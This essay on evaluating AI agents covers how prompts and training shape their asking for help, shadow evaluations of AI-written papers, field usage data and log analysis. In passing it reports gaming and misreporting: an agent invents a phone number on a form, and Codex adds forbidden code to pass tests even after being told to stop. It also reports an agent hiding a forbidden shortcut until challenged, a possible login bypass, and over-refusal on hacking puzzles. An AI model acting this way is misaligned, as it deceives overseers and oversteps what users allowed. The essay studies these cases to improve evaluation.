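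More recent advice is less absolute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends keeping words like "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions, and using decision rules for matters of judgement, such as when to ask. Its sample prompt tells the model to ask only when the missing information "would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk". For GPT-5.6, OpenAI suggested telling the model when to ask about an important ambiguity.

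With GPT-6 Astra, in autumn 2026, the default had apparently reversed. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Astra is "more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would make assumptions", and it may stop when the user expected it to continue. OpenAI offers several prompts to counter this. One instructs the model to infer what the user wants and persist until the job is done, unless an action is clearly destructive or irreversible. Another instructs it to complete all the work it already has permission for before asking the user a question.

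OpenAI published no figures on how often Astra asks. Astra's 65% on the HiL-Bench leaderboard in October, far above GPT-5.4's score in April, fits the description but could have other causes. If the description is right, an evaluator who copies an old persistence block into a test of Astra could bring back the reluctance to ask that OpenAI had reduced. OpenAI also warns that Astra is more sensitive than its predecessors to instructions in any file it reads, so a forgotten line in the scaffold could have the same effect.

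### Why the same instruction can help and harm

Telling an agent to keep going can help on one test and hurt on another, as the following invented numbers illustrate.

Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks when it works through to the end. On a benchmark where nobody can reply, it stops early in 20% of runs to ask whether it should continue, and all those runs fail. It scores 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. An instruction to keep going removes the early stops and raises the score to 80%, although the agent is no better at coding.

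The same agent might instead face tasks that each lack one detail, with a person who will supply it if asked. Without the instruction, the agent asks in half of its runs and guesses correctly in one tenth of the rest, so it scores 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 44%. If the instruction makes it ask in only 5% of runs, its score drops to 0.8 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 12%.

In a test set that mixes complete and incomplete tasks, the instruction raises the average score as long as fewer than about a third of the tasks are missing a detail. Developers who tune their prompts on benchmarks of complete tasks will always find that it helps. If nobody is there to supply the missing detail, the instruction helps slightly even on incomplete tasks, because the agent sometimes guesses correctly instead of failing with its question unanswered.

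OpenAI's result for GPT-4.1 partly supports the first half of this account, though it came from three reminders used together. The second half lacks a direct test because nobody in these studies ran a persistence block on tasks with details removed. The nearest evidence is the nine-point drop that Pu and colleagues found with their prompt about a busy executive. That prompt still allowed important questions, so banning all questions might cause a larger drop.

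### Four instructions for the bookkeeping agent

The agent that moves a firm's accounts can show how four common kinds of delegation instruction might differ. Suppose it now needs three things: a password that is already in its files, a login code sent to the owner's phone, and the right category for a $600 payment to a furniture shop. Only the owner can classify the payment, because the agent can't tell whether she bought a desk for the office or a table for her home. The bookkeeping service will accept either classification.

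The predictions below are for an agent that is somewhat reluctant to ask, like most of those in the 2025 experiments.

| Instruction | Password in the files | Login code | Furniture payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about help | Finds it | Retries, then stops | Guesses |
| "Work autonomously" | Finds it | Retries for longer or looks for a way round | Guesses, perhaps leaving a note |
| "Unnecessary requests count against you" | Searches harder before asking | Probably asks, because it is stuck | Guesses |
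| The same, plus "you may always ask for login codes and for facts only the owner knows" | Searches harder before asking | Asks | Asks, if it notices the problem |

The prediction for prompts that don't mention questions has the most support. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that their models almost never asked unless the prompt invited questions, even when most of the report was missing. This prediction is also the most likely to be out of date. If OpenAI's description is accurate, GPT-6 Astra would probably ask about both the code and the payment without being told to, and an evaluator whose prompt didn't mention questions would lose little.

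The instruction "Work autonomously" should have its largest effect on a model like Astra, which otherwise asks more questions. OpenAI recommends such wording to reduce questions, but it hasn't published how large the effect is or how much harm it does when a detail is missing. The wording might also make the agent more likely to look for a way to log in without the code from the owner's phone. If it found one, the script would record a success, but the owner might well consider it a break-in.

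The App Store team combined the wording about unnecessary requests with a free list, so their run doesn't separate the effects of the two. The neutral wording in *Ambig-SWE* also discouraged unnecessary questions, and under it Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed 81% of the incomplete tasks. The moderate wording dropped that instruction but also differed in several other ways, so the whole improvement can't be credited to dropping it. *Ambig-SWE* never said that a needless question would lower the agent's mark.

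None of these experiments tested a free list separately. By the rule for when asking is worthwhile, a free list should help with whatever it covers, so its effect on the furniture payment would depend on what it includes. If it included only CAPTCHAs and login codes, the agent might conclude that other questions were *not* free and become more inclined to guess. That is a reason to list kinds of information, such as facts about the owner, instead of a few examples.

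### Whether training makes agents reluctant

If prompts explain only part of the reluctance, training may explain some of the rest. Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that a script can mark. When the instructions are complete and nobody is there to answer, asking a question uses up a turn and earns no reward. An agent trained on thousands of such tasks could learn not to ask. This explanation is plausible but mostly conjecture.

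Elfeki and colleagues make a version of this argument. They say that neither training for task completion nor training on people's preferences penalises an agent "for confidently solving the wrong problem". They also note that each family of models failed in its own way on both database and software tasks, and they infer that training produced these habits. The consistency suggests that the causes lie in the models, but it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible, or that training made any of the models ask less than they did before.

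Their own training run provides the firmest evidence in this area, but for the reverse effect. Rewarding good questions made Qwen3 32B ask better ones. Training can therefore increase appropriate asking, but this doesn't show that another kind of training caused the poor asking. Another guess is that the model asked poorly from the start because people seldom write down the questions they ask while they code, which would leave it few examples to learn from.

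*Ambig-SWE* compares Qwen 3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4, which perform about equally well on SWE-bench. When strongly encouraged to ask questions, Qwen never did, while Sonnet 4 asked on about 82% of the incomplete tasks. This suggests that coding skill doesn't explain the difference. Qwen appeared to follow a fixed routine for such problems, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect its training, though they didn't have access to it. Training can't be the only factor, however. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had similar training, according to the researchers, but under the moderate wording Haiku 3.5 missed 90% of the incomplete tasks and Sonnet 3.5 missed 9%, so size or skill at following instructions must matter as well.

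OpenAI's complaint that GPT-5 deferred too much seems to contradict the idea that agents are reluctant to ask, especially since later models in the GPT-5 series asked so little on HiL-Bench, but the two observations may concern different kinds of question. Cursor's complaint was mainly that the model asked for permission to go ahead with a plan, while the HiL-Bench agents failed to ask for facts. An agent can do both, checking whether it may start and then inventing the details. With such an agent, an instruction against asking for permission might suppress useful questions along with needless ones, as might training that discouraged handing back to the user.

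The change in GPT-6 Astra is further evidence that developers can influence how much a model asks. OpenAI says it designed the model to collaborate better and that the model asks more as a result. The company hasn't said what it changed in training or published a comparison that holds everything else fixed.

Researchers could directly test whether training causes under-asking by training copies of one model in two ways. Some copies would train on fully specified coding tasks with nobody to answer questions, and others on a mix of fully specified and incomplete tasks with a person or simulated user available. Researchers would then test all the copies and the original model on new tasks of both kinds. If the copies trained without a user asked less than the original when details were missing, that would show that training can cause under-asking.

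## AI research tasks with and without human guidance

When researchers removed details from coding tasks, the simulated user always knew the missing answer. In research, often nobody knows the answer yet, so a supervisor can easily go beyond clearing obstacles and do part of the research. Two experiments from 2026 help distinguish these kinds of assistance. In the first, agents worked almost alone and wrote papers that experts rejected. In the second, an agent failed alone but succeeded once its supervisor joined in.

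### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then reviewed the result as if it were a conference submission. This method, which the team calls a *shadow evaluation*, suits open-ended questions that a script can't grade, and it prevents the agent from looking up the answer.

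One task was to find out whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data, but not when the data change harmlessly.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the scaffold from the App Store run. Each had $3,000 of API credit, GPU time for experiments, a virtual machine and access to the open web. They had five days, which the team later extended to six. The original authors helped set the budgets but gave no hints about promising approaches. The agents also had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model given only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

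The agents did the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system folder, the agent found the fault and fixed it. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The only technical obstacle the agents couldn't overcome was a bug in OpenClaw.

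The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1. The agent in the alarm study had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found the choice of experiments bizarre and the prose so hedged that it obscured the findings.

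Kirgis and colleagues told the agents about the evaluation and its criteria, but don't report what they said about asking people for help. They also don't report any requests for help. Readers therefore can't tell whether the agents knew they could ask, or whether they were reluctant to.

The agents came closest to making a request at the original deadline, when they handed in drafts that their own reviewer had marked "Weak Reject". Both included a note on what they would do with more time. The team wanted to see the best the agents could do, so it gave them another day. The personality agent spent nine hours of that day testing a new method, which failed. The alarm agent finished with another "Weak Reject".

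The team lists three interventions: the extension, a repair that let OpenClaw restart after its bug crashed a session, and a request to rewrite both papers because the prose was so hard to follow. The rewrite request helped with the skill being tested, since clear writing is part of producing a publishable paper. Reviewers still gave the papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity.

Both agents left most of their money unspent, although they could check their budgets at any time and the team had encouraged them to use what remained. The personality agent used just over a third of its API credit and the alarm agent about 40%. One also never used the review that the team had paid for. Evaluators who want to draw out more of an agent's ability therefore can't assume that it will use a helper just because one is available.

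The team repeated the alarm study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, using a scaffold that restarted the agent with a fresh review of its draft whenever it stopped early. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out ideas, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a real dataset with shifted data, whereas the Claude agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were still too small to support firm conclusions, and the team judged that it had made no new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues don't report a grade from the original authors for this paper.

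An agent that has run out of money could reasonably ask for more, because only a person can grant it. More money might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol run larger experiments. It probably wouldn't have fixed the Claude papers, because their agents had more than half of their money left.

### Would more help have changed the verdict?

Help with incidental obstacles would probably have changed little, because the agents had cleared nearly all of them themselves and the team had dealt with the remaining bug. The team's fix involved restarts, each of which lost some of the information the agent was working with. But the alarm agent restarted 14 times and the personality agent five, and the team found no corresponding difference in quality. In the earlier formula, the chance of clearing the obstacles was close to 1, so a low score mostly reflects low ability at the target skill.

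More criticism might not have helped either, because the agents already had plenty of it. Africa objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied, and the agent's own reviewer had also called them "hand-picked". Nguyen objected to the leap from a few failed signals to a general conclusion, and the AI reviews included nearly the same complaint. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the experiments that had drawn the criticism.

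A human expert could still have helped by pointing out which flaws mattered most. The AI reviews listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. An expert could have told the personality agent to ignore the wording and start again with better data, which might well have produced a better paper. But the evaluation was partly testing whether the agents could tell which flaws were fatal, so the expert would have deserved some of the credit for the improvement.

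An instruction to start again is harder to classify, since it contains no research idea. Whether it would work depends on why the agents failed. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that some of their coauthors think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they became locked into their first conclusions. An agent locked into its first conclusions might recover if told to start again, and a scaffold could send that instruction on a timer without any human. An agent that lacks creativity would get stuck again in the same way.

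The team told the agents not to begin writing until they had explored for 48 hours, unless a second copy of the model judged that they had explored enough. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. This shows that the agents didn't reliably follow advice to keep looking, but because the rule allowed an exception, it doesn't show what a compulsory fresh start would do.

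The set-up also required each agent to deliver a paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that having no option to abstain may have pushed the alarm agent towards its negative result. A human researcher could tell her supervisor that the approach had failed and ask whether to continue. An evaluator could give an agent the same option and count a well-timed report of failure as a partial success.

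There was no guided run to compare with the unguided ones, so these are inferences from logs and reviews. A direct test would use three groups of agents. The first would get answers to practical questions only, the second would be told to start over halfway through, and the third would get an expert's ranking of the flaws in their drafts. Other experts would then grade all the papers without knowing which group each came from. If only the third group improved, the unguided agents probably lacked expert judgement. If the second group improved as well, the unguided scores would have understated what the model could do with a very small change to its set-up.

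The rejections are limited evidence about AI research in general because the evaluation covered only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human researchers. The results also depend on the model and how much it reasons. Earlier trial runs without extended reasoning produced worse papers, and the team plans to repeat the evaluation with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

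### Training a transformer to be a computer

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who coauthored the App Store paper, gave one of his agents the kind of guidance that agents did not get in the shadow evaluations. In *Can You Train a Computer?* (March 2026), he described asking Claude Code and Codex to build a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that works as a simple computer.

The computer has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which takes three numbers, a, b and c. The computer subtracts the value at address a from the value at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or less, it jumps to instruction c. Otherwise it goes on to the next instruction. With enough memory, a programmer can write any program this way. The transformer receives the program and memory contents, carries out one instruction, and receives its own output as the next input.

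Papailiopoulos and his colleagues had already built such a transformer in 2023 by choosing its weights by hand. He now wanted to know whether training could find the weights. One of his students had tried for a couple of weeks and failed. An ordinary program could generate as many correct steps as needed for training, so he thought an agent might solve the problem just by continuing to try.

Both agents got the same prompt, which let them train the weights or set them by hand but barred them from writing the SUBLEQ rules into the network as ordinary code. Both tried training first, and it didn't work. Codex then added ordinary code to the network piece by piece until the network passed the tests. Claude Code set the weights by hand but at first also took a forbidden shortcut. When Papailiopoulos asked whether the result was a real transformer, Claude Code admitted that it wasn't and rebuilt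 it properly.

Claude Code therefore produced a valid solution to the prompt after one challenge, but neither agent trained a computer. An evaluator who relied only on the test suite would have recorded a success for Codex as well, an error unrelated to human help.

In the second round, Papailiopoulos cared more about getting a trained computer than about testing the agents, so he began to steer. Codex received about 26 messages over two sessions and Claude Code 22 in one. A count of interventions would suggest that Codex had slightly more help, but the contents were very different:

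| Message | Agent | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Use the laptop's graphics chip | Codex | Removed a practical obstacle |
| Try a bigger model | Codex | A general research hint |
| Don't quit until it's solved | Codex | Encouragement |
| Objections to changes that broke the transformer design | Claude Code | Enforced the rules |
| Break each number into bytes | Claude Code | A central idea |
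| Match the size of a historic computer | Claude Code | Set the scale of the problem |

Papailiopoulos calls his suggestion about bytes arguably the most important reason the training worked. Claude Code had been treating each of about 65,000 possible numbers as a separate symbol for the network to learn. He asked why it didn't split the numbers into bytes, which led to a design with only 256 symbols. He writes, "I co-designed the solution."

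The problem itself also became easier. Claude Code's final computer had 32 memory cells, each holding a number from −128 to 127, while Codex was working with numbers up to about eight million, positive or negative. Codex correctly found that its network made mistakes on large values, but Claude Code's computer couldn't hold values that large. Papailiopoulos thinks Codex would probably have succeeded too if he had steered it towards smaller numbers.

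The network Claude Code trained got all of about 3,700 new single steps right. It also ran programs it had never seen in training, such as division and square roots, with more than 99.5% accuracy over roughly 800 tests. Claude Code did all the engineering and contributed some of the ideas about the order of the training examples. Codex produced 27 versions over about 36 hours, but none reached the required 99% accuracy, and it kept adding forbidden code even after Papailiopoulos told it to stop.

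The success shows that Claude Code could carry out a good research direction. If the target skill was finding a way to train the computer, the result would overstate what the agent could do alone, because a human supplied part of the solution. The result is one fair demonstration if the target skill was engineering under an expert's direction, since guidance is part of that task.

The experiment doesn't show that reluctance to ask caused the first failures. Papailiopoulos doesn't report any agent asking for the ideas he supplied, and before the project he knew of no solution that an agent could have asked for. He arrived at his suggestion by watching the agent's attempt and questioning one of its choices. An agent that asked more questions might have prompted that conversation sooner, but it would still have needed a supervisor who could see the problem.

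Papailiopoulos says he would reject the comparison if he were reviewing it as a paper, because the agents had different guidance and different versions of the problem. His conclusion that direction mattered more than encouragement is plausible, but it is based on one project with each agent.

### When more human effort adds little

An agent's finished work doesn't always reflect the help it was offered. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, studied this by plotting the quality of the result against the user's effort. Effort can be measured by the number of turns the user takes or the amount of text she has to read. Their overall measure of quality takes the best result reached at any point in each collaboration and averages it over all tasks.

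In simulated travel planning, additional user effort often brought little or no improvement over an agent that worked alone. This is striking because the measure ignores later declines, so if a fifth round of comments made an itinerary worse, the earlier, better version would still count.

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to agents handling each immediate request without a coherent plan for the whole task. The agents in the shadow evaluations similarly answered reviewers' objections one by one without reconsidering the project. In both cases, the agents received feedback but did not use it well, so making them more willing to ask for feedback would have been a poor remedy.

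Travel planning with 2025 agents differs somewhat from current AI research, and a simulated collaborator may give less useful comments than an expert would. But the finding does mean that an evaluator shouldn't assume every intervention raises the score. Some interventions change nothing, and a few may take more effort than they are worth. Shen and colleagues describe a mathematics professor who got one useful idea from an agent's many flawed proofs, but later thought he would have been faster without the agent.

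### How often people step in at work

Records from real use cover far more tasks than these experiments. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that over half of OpenAI researchers' successful 4–8 hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one intervention.

The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, not how long the agent ran. An "agentic classifier", presumably a model that examines each session in several steps, judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome. This probably left out many open-ended questions like those in the shadow evaluations, where even experts find it hard to judge success. OpenAI doesn't define "intervention" in its account of the method, so a correction to the agent's reasoning and a reply to a simple question might both count.

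OpenAI takes the figure as evidence that agents still need significant human steering. But the figure only measures how often people stepped in, and some of those tasks would have succeeded anyway. Suppose 55 of every 100 successful tasks included an intervention. The number that would have succeeded without one could be anywhere from 45, if every intervention was essential, to 100, if none was.

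The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show whether the interventions helped. If researchers stepped in on 55% of all tasks and their help had no effect, 55% of the successes would still include an intervention. Comparing these with failed tasks would help a little, but people probably step in more when a task is going badly, which could make useful help look harmful. To find out how many interventions were necessary, OpenAI would have to withhold help from a random share of tasks and see how many still succeeded. "One or more" also doesn't show whether a typical successful task involved a single reply or an afternoon of supervision.

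Other figures in the same publication suggest that researchers now need less help with technical problems. Fewer of them post in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting reported falling attendance. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote. This fits the two research experiments, in which agents handled technical obstacles well but depended on people for direction.

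In a February 2026 study of its coding product, Claude Code, Anthropic compared how often Claude asked for clarification with how often users interrupted it. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces part of the text. The comparison covers 500,000 interactive sessions, according to the captions on MarketNews. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to a summary by Cosmic, a software company.

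These agents do ask questions, at least in interactive use. The rate alone can't show whether they ask enough, because the usage figures don't separate appropriate requests from unnecessary ones and can't include the times when an agent should have asked but guessed without anyone noticing.

Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports that when Claude stopped, it did so to offer a choice of approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information in 21% and to clarify a vague request in 13%. When users interrupted Claude, they did so to supply missing technical context in 32% of cases. Some of those interruptions were probably cases of under-asking, in which the user volunteered a fact that Claude needed before Claude asked for it.

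If the same shares hold for the most complex goals, Claude stopped to gather information or clarify a request in about 5.6% of turns, and users interrupted with missing context in about 2.3%. The 2.3% is a rough indication of where to look for under-asking, because users can also supply a missing fact in their next message without interrupting, and the agent may have been about to ask when they interrupted. An evaluator would have to read the sessions to measure under-asking.

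Inside Anthropic, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, even as the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models may have needed less help, or employees may have learned to give clearer instructions at the start. The intervention figure also covers all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks.

How much a person can help depends on what she knows. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Sessions with novices met the strictest standard of success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% with novices and 15% with experts.

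Anthropic compared sessions on similar work of similar value, but a model rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a successful session could have made its user look more expert. Even if part of the difference is real, a success rate from everyday use reflects both the agent and its user. The same agent would score higher with a supervisor like Papailiopoulos than with someone who could only read out a login code.

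## Recording and judging human help

The supervisor affects the score, so readers can't interpret a success rate unless the evaluator reports what the supervisor did. The evaluator has to record the help and judge whether the agent needed it. The hardest cases to judge are those where the agent should have asked for help but didn't, because there is no message to examine.

### Four ways to classify requests

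Evaluators can read the log after the run, as the App Store team did. This works for any task, including one with unforeseen obstacles. A careful reader can also find places where the agent should have asked for help but instead entered a fact it could not have known. But nothing in the log marks these places, and the App Store team found the invented phone number only in a later round of review.

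Evaluators who plant gaps beforehand, as in HiL-Bench, can count each gap the agent never asks about as a missed request. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, uses a language model to compare the agent's questions with a list of "ask-only" information for each task. The agents worded their questions well once they decided to ask, but often failed to recognise that they needed to.

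A list of planted gaps covers only those its makers thought of, and in HiL-Bench a sensible question about anything else lowers the agent's precision. Checking questions against a list of requirements can also make requests for confirmation look needless. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, compared 609 questions with the requirements of each task. It found that 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% matched no requirement. Many of the 53% may still have been appropriate. On tasks that called for an action, agents asked a question in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the action first, and most of these questions were requests for confirmation. Agents asked in 16% of cases where the user had told them to act.

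An evaluator can also remove a detail and rerun the task, as Pu and colleagues did, to see whether the detail affects the result. This method can't detect harm that the score doesn't measure. Apple approved the app with a fictional phone number, so an evaluator using this method would probably conclude that the agent didn't need the real one. Repeated trials are also impractical for tasks as slow and expensive as the App Store run.

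An automatic classifier, like the one OpenAI used on its researchers' sessions, can count interventions across thousands of runs and takes the least work at that scale. But it counts only help that someone gave, so an agent that guesses instead of asking could finish with no interventions recorded.

| Method | Can it find a request the agent never made? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the log afterwards | Sometimes, if the reader notices a guess | Guesses that look like known facts |
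| Planting gaps beforehand | Yes, for the planted gaps | Gaps that nobody planted |
| Testing whether a detail changes the outcome | Yes, if its absence lowers the score | Harm that the score ignores |
| Counting interventions with a classifier | No | Guesses, and whether the help was necessary |

Evaluators can combine these methods by using planted gaps to test the people who read the logs. Suppose an agent silently guesses at 20 planted gaps and the readers notice 14. If the same readers find seven silent guesses in ordinary logs, the true number is probably about ten. It could be higher if planted gaps are easier to spot than natural ones.

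### A procedure for judging a request

Whichever method they use, evaluators need a consistent definition of an appropriate request for help. The four questions below combine the distinctions these studies draw, but they are a proposal, not an established standard.

1. *Did a rule reserve the step for a person?* The rule might come from the user, the evaluator or a company such as Apple. If there is one, the request is appropriate, even if the agent has the information and access to go ahead.
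2. *Was the information already within the agent's reach?* If the agent could have found it in its files or with its tools in a reasonable time, the request is unnecessary.
3. *Would a competent human in the same position have asked?* This settles cases where the agent lacks the information but could make an assumption. The judge should consider how likely the assumption is to be wrong, how much harm it could do and how easily someone could undo it.
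4. *Would the answer supply part of the target skill?* This doesn't affect whether the request was appropriate. It determines whether a success after the answer still counts as the agent's own.

Judges should ask the same questions about each point where the agent made an assumption without asking. They can find those points by checking whether each important value the agent entered came from a file, a tool's output or a person's answer. A value with no source is probably a guess. This check would have exposed the invented phone number.

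Suppose an agent has to move a small shop's stock and supplier records to new software. The target skill is data migration, which includes matching the fields, converting the records and checking the result. The owner has told the agent not to delete anything without her approval. During the job, it makes six requests:

| Request | Reserved for a person? | Within reach? | Would a competent human ask? | Would the answer supply target skill? | Verdict |
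|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the password for the old system?" (It is in the handover notes.) | No | Yes | No | No | Unnecessary |
| "What login code did the new service send to your phone?" | No | No | Yes | No | Appropriate |
| "The copy is complete. May I delete the old records?" | Yes | Not relevant | Yes | No | Appropriate |
| "The old system lists 12 scarves. Does that mean 12 scarves or 12 boxes?" | No | No | Yes | No | Appropriate |
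| "The import rejects the date column. What should I change?" | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unnecessary |
| "Forty products have no current price. Should I use the last sale price?" | No | Disputed | Disputed | No | Disputed |

The scarf question shows why the evaluator needs to record who raised the problem first. The agent noticed that the unit was unclear, which is part of checking a migration, and only the owner knew the answer. If she had given the same fact before the agent noticed the problem, she would have done part of the checking that the evaluation was meant to test.

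The date question is a request for help with the migration itself. The helper can keep the result valid by declining to answer. Pu and colleagues built a simulated user that answered only questions about the missing details and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgement.

Two careful judges could disagree about the prices. One might say the agent could have used the last sale price from the shop's sales history and listed the forty products for the owner to check. The other might reply that the last sale price could be a clearance price from two years ago. The owner decides the right price, and the new software might print shelf labels overnight, before the owner checks the prices.

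The judges might agree if they knew the owner would review the records before the shop used them, since a wrong price would then do little harm. If they still disagree, the evaluator should report the request as disputed instead of picking a side. The evaluator could prevent the dispute in future runs by stating in the delegation instruction who sets prices.

### What ten evaluations recorded

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that open-world evaluations permit human help with incidental obstacles and that evaluators "record precisely when, why, and how humans step in". They also advise evaluators to specify in advance what kind of intervention they will allow and how much. Otherwise the helper has to decide what to allow during the run, when she may already want the agent to succeed.

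They also recommend stating which capability the test measures, analysing and publishing the logs, doing dry runs, reporting the cost and monitoring the agent in real time. They suggest using a second agent to flag anomalies, which might have caught the invented phone number before Apple received the form.

In a survey of ten open-world evaluations from February 2025 to March 2026, Kapoor and colleagues describe the human role in each as setup-only, monitoring, collaborative or mixed:

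| Evaluation | Human role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokemon | Setup-only | Made progress in the game but got stuck in one area for about 80 hours |
| AI Village, where agents pursue open-ended goals together | Setup-only | Built word games and launched a newsletter, but often made things up or went round in loops |
| Cursor's web browser | Setup-only | Displayed real sites but was far from production quality |
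| Epoch AI's office tasks | Setup-only | Partly succeeded but failed at basic on-screen operations |
| Design tool built with Codex | Setup-only | Kept to its plan for about 25 hours |
| Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's office | Monitoring | Made a weekly profit in its second phase, but people tricked it into giving away stock |
| Anthropic's C compiler | Monitoring | Compiled the Linux kernel and passed 99% of a demanding test suite |
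| vinext, a remake of the web framework Next.js | Collaborative | Covered 94% of the original's programming interface |
| Nanochat autoresearch | Collaborative | Made the training of a small language model at least 11% faster |
| Training a transformer to be a computer | Mixed | Failed alone and succeeded with guidance |

An engineer and an agent reached the 94% for vinext together, guided by existing test suites, so the result doesn't show how much the agent could have done alone. The compiler result is stronger evidence of what the agent can do, because people mainly watched, but the label doesn't show what they did when they saw a problem.

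Failures without human help are also hard to interpret. One of Epoch's tasks was to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. Failing at the on-screen steps is relevant if the aim was to test whether an agent can operate web pages, but a person could have done the clicking if the aim was to test the intellectual part of an office job. The 80 hours in Pokemon are different because finding the way is a large part of the game, so a hint would have supplied some of the skill being tested.

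The labels are rough. Kapoor and colleagues' table lists Claude Plays Pokemon as setup-only, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a task with human intervention. They classify the human role in nanochat as collaborative, yet write that the agent had full autonomy to change the model's design and training settings. Both descriptions of nanochat could be correct at different levels, since Andrej Karpathy built the pipeline in which the agent worked. But a one-word label can't show how often a person stepped in or what they contributed. The App Store run, with eight hours of preparation, daily monitoring and five interventions, would be equally hard to label.

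### What logs show and what they miss

Evaluators can learn from reading logs that an agent failed because of a faulty test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, which Peter Kirgis and others published in May 2026, examines the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The researchers looked for tasks that agents almost never solved, especially ones where more capable agents did relatively worse. They then checked whether an agent had failed even though it followed the written policy and did what the customer reasonably wanted.

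Twenty-five of the tasks had faults. Nine had an answer key that contradicted the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 agents.

Removing tasks that agents usually fail would raise the average even if those tasks were difficult rather than faulty. The correction therefore depends on judging correctly which tasks were faulty, and careful judges didn't always agree. The Princeton-led team and a separate team at Amazon reviewed the same 50 tasks and agreed on 41 of them (82%). GPT-5 agreed with the Princeton-led team on 72%. It found 23 of the 25 tasks that team considered faulty but also flagged 12 others. A model can therefore find candidates for a person to check, but using GPT-5's labels alone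 would have removed 35 of the 50 tasks.

An agreement rate also has to be compared with chance. Each human team flagged about half the tasks, so they would have agreed on about 50% by luck. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.64 between the two human teams and 0.44 between GPT-5 and the Princeton-led team. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters more when most requests fall into one category. If two judges each call 90% of requests appropriate at random, they will agree 82% of the time, but their kappa will be 0.

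The UK AI Security Institute found a different kind of hidden failure when it analysed 6,390 transcripts in which nine models attempted 71 hacking puzzles ten times each. One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, and these refusals counted as ordinary failures in its score. Three older models often stopped work to say that the task was impossible, ask for more information or tell the user what to do. In a sample of unsolved tasks, 20–60% of their messages contained such statements. The newest model from each of the two developers almost never made them.

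The institute treated requests for help as one sign of a *soft refusal*, in which a model stops engaging with a task without openly refusing. This was reasonable in a test that told agents to work without user input and automatically prompted them to continue whenever they sent a message without a tool call. In a test with a helper, the same approach would misclassify appropriate requests as refusals. One model wrote that it couldn't continue because it lacked access to the program it was supposed to analyse. A scanner that reads only the agent's message can't distinguish giving up from reporting a real fault, because the difference depends on whether the program was there.

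The institute's scanners had other limits. They examined messages one at a time and didn't read the models' private reasoning, and the researchers only spot-checked the results. The institute also says it is unclear whether fixing these problems would have let the models solve more puzzles.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking a sample of the logs in which a scanner found nothing. When Dubois and colleagues searched logs for common refusal phrases, they found a few cases but missed others, because models refused in many different ways. The sample needs to be fairly large when the behaviour is rare. If 5% of the unflagged logs contain a missed case, a reader who checks 20 of them has a 36% chance of finding none, and would need to check 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

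Missing requests for help are especially hard for scanners to detect. The institute got more reliable results from scanning single messages than whole transcripts. But to recognise a missing request, the judge has to compare what the agent did with all the information it had at the time, which may be spread over thousands of messages. Tracing each important value to its source would split this comparison into smaller searches.

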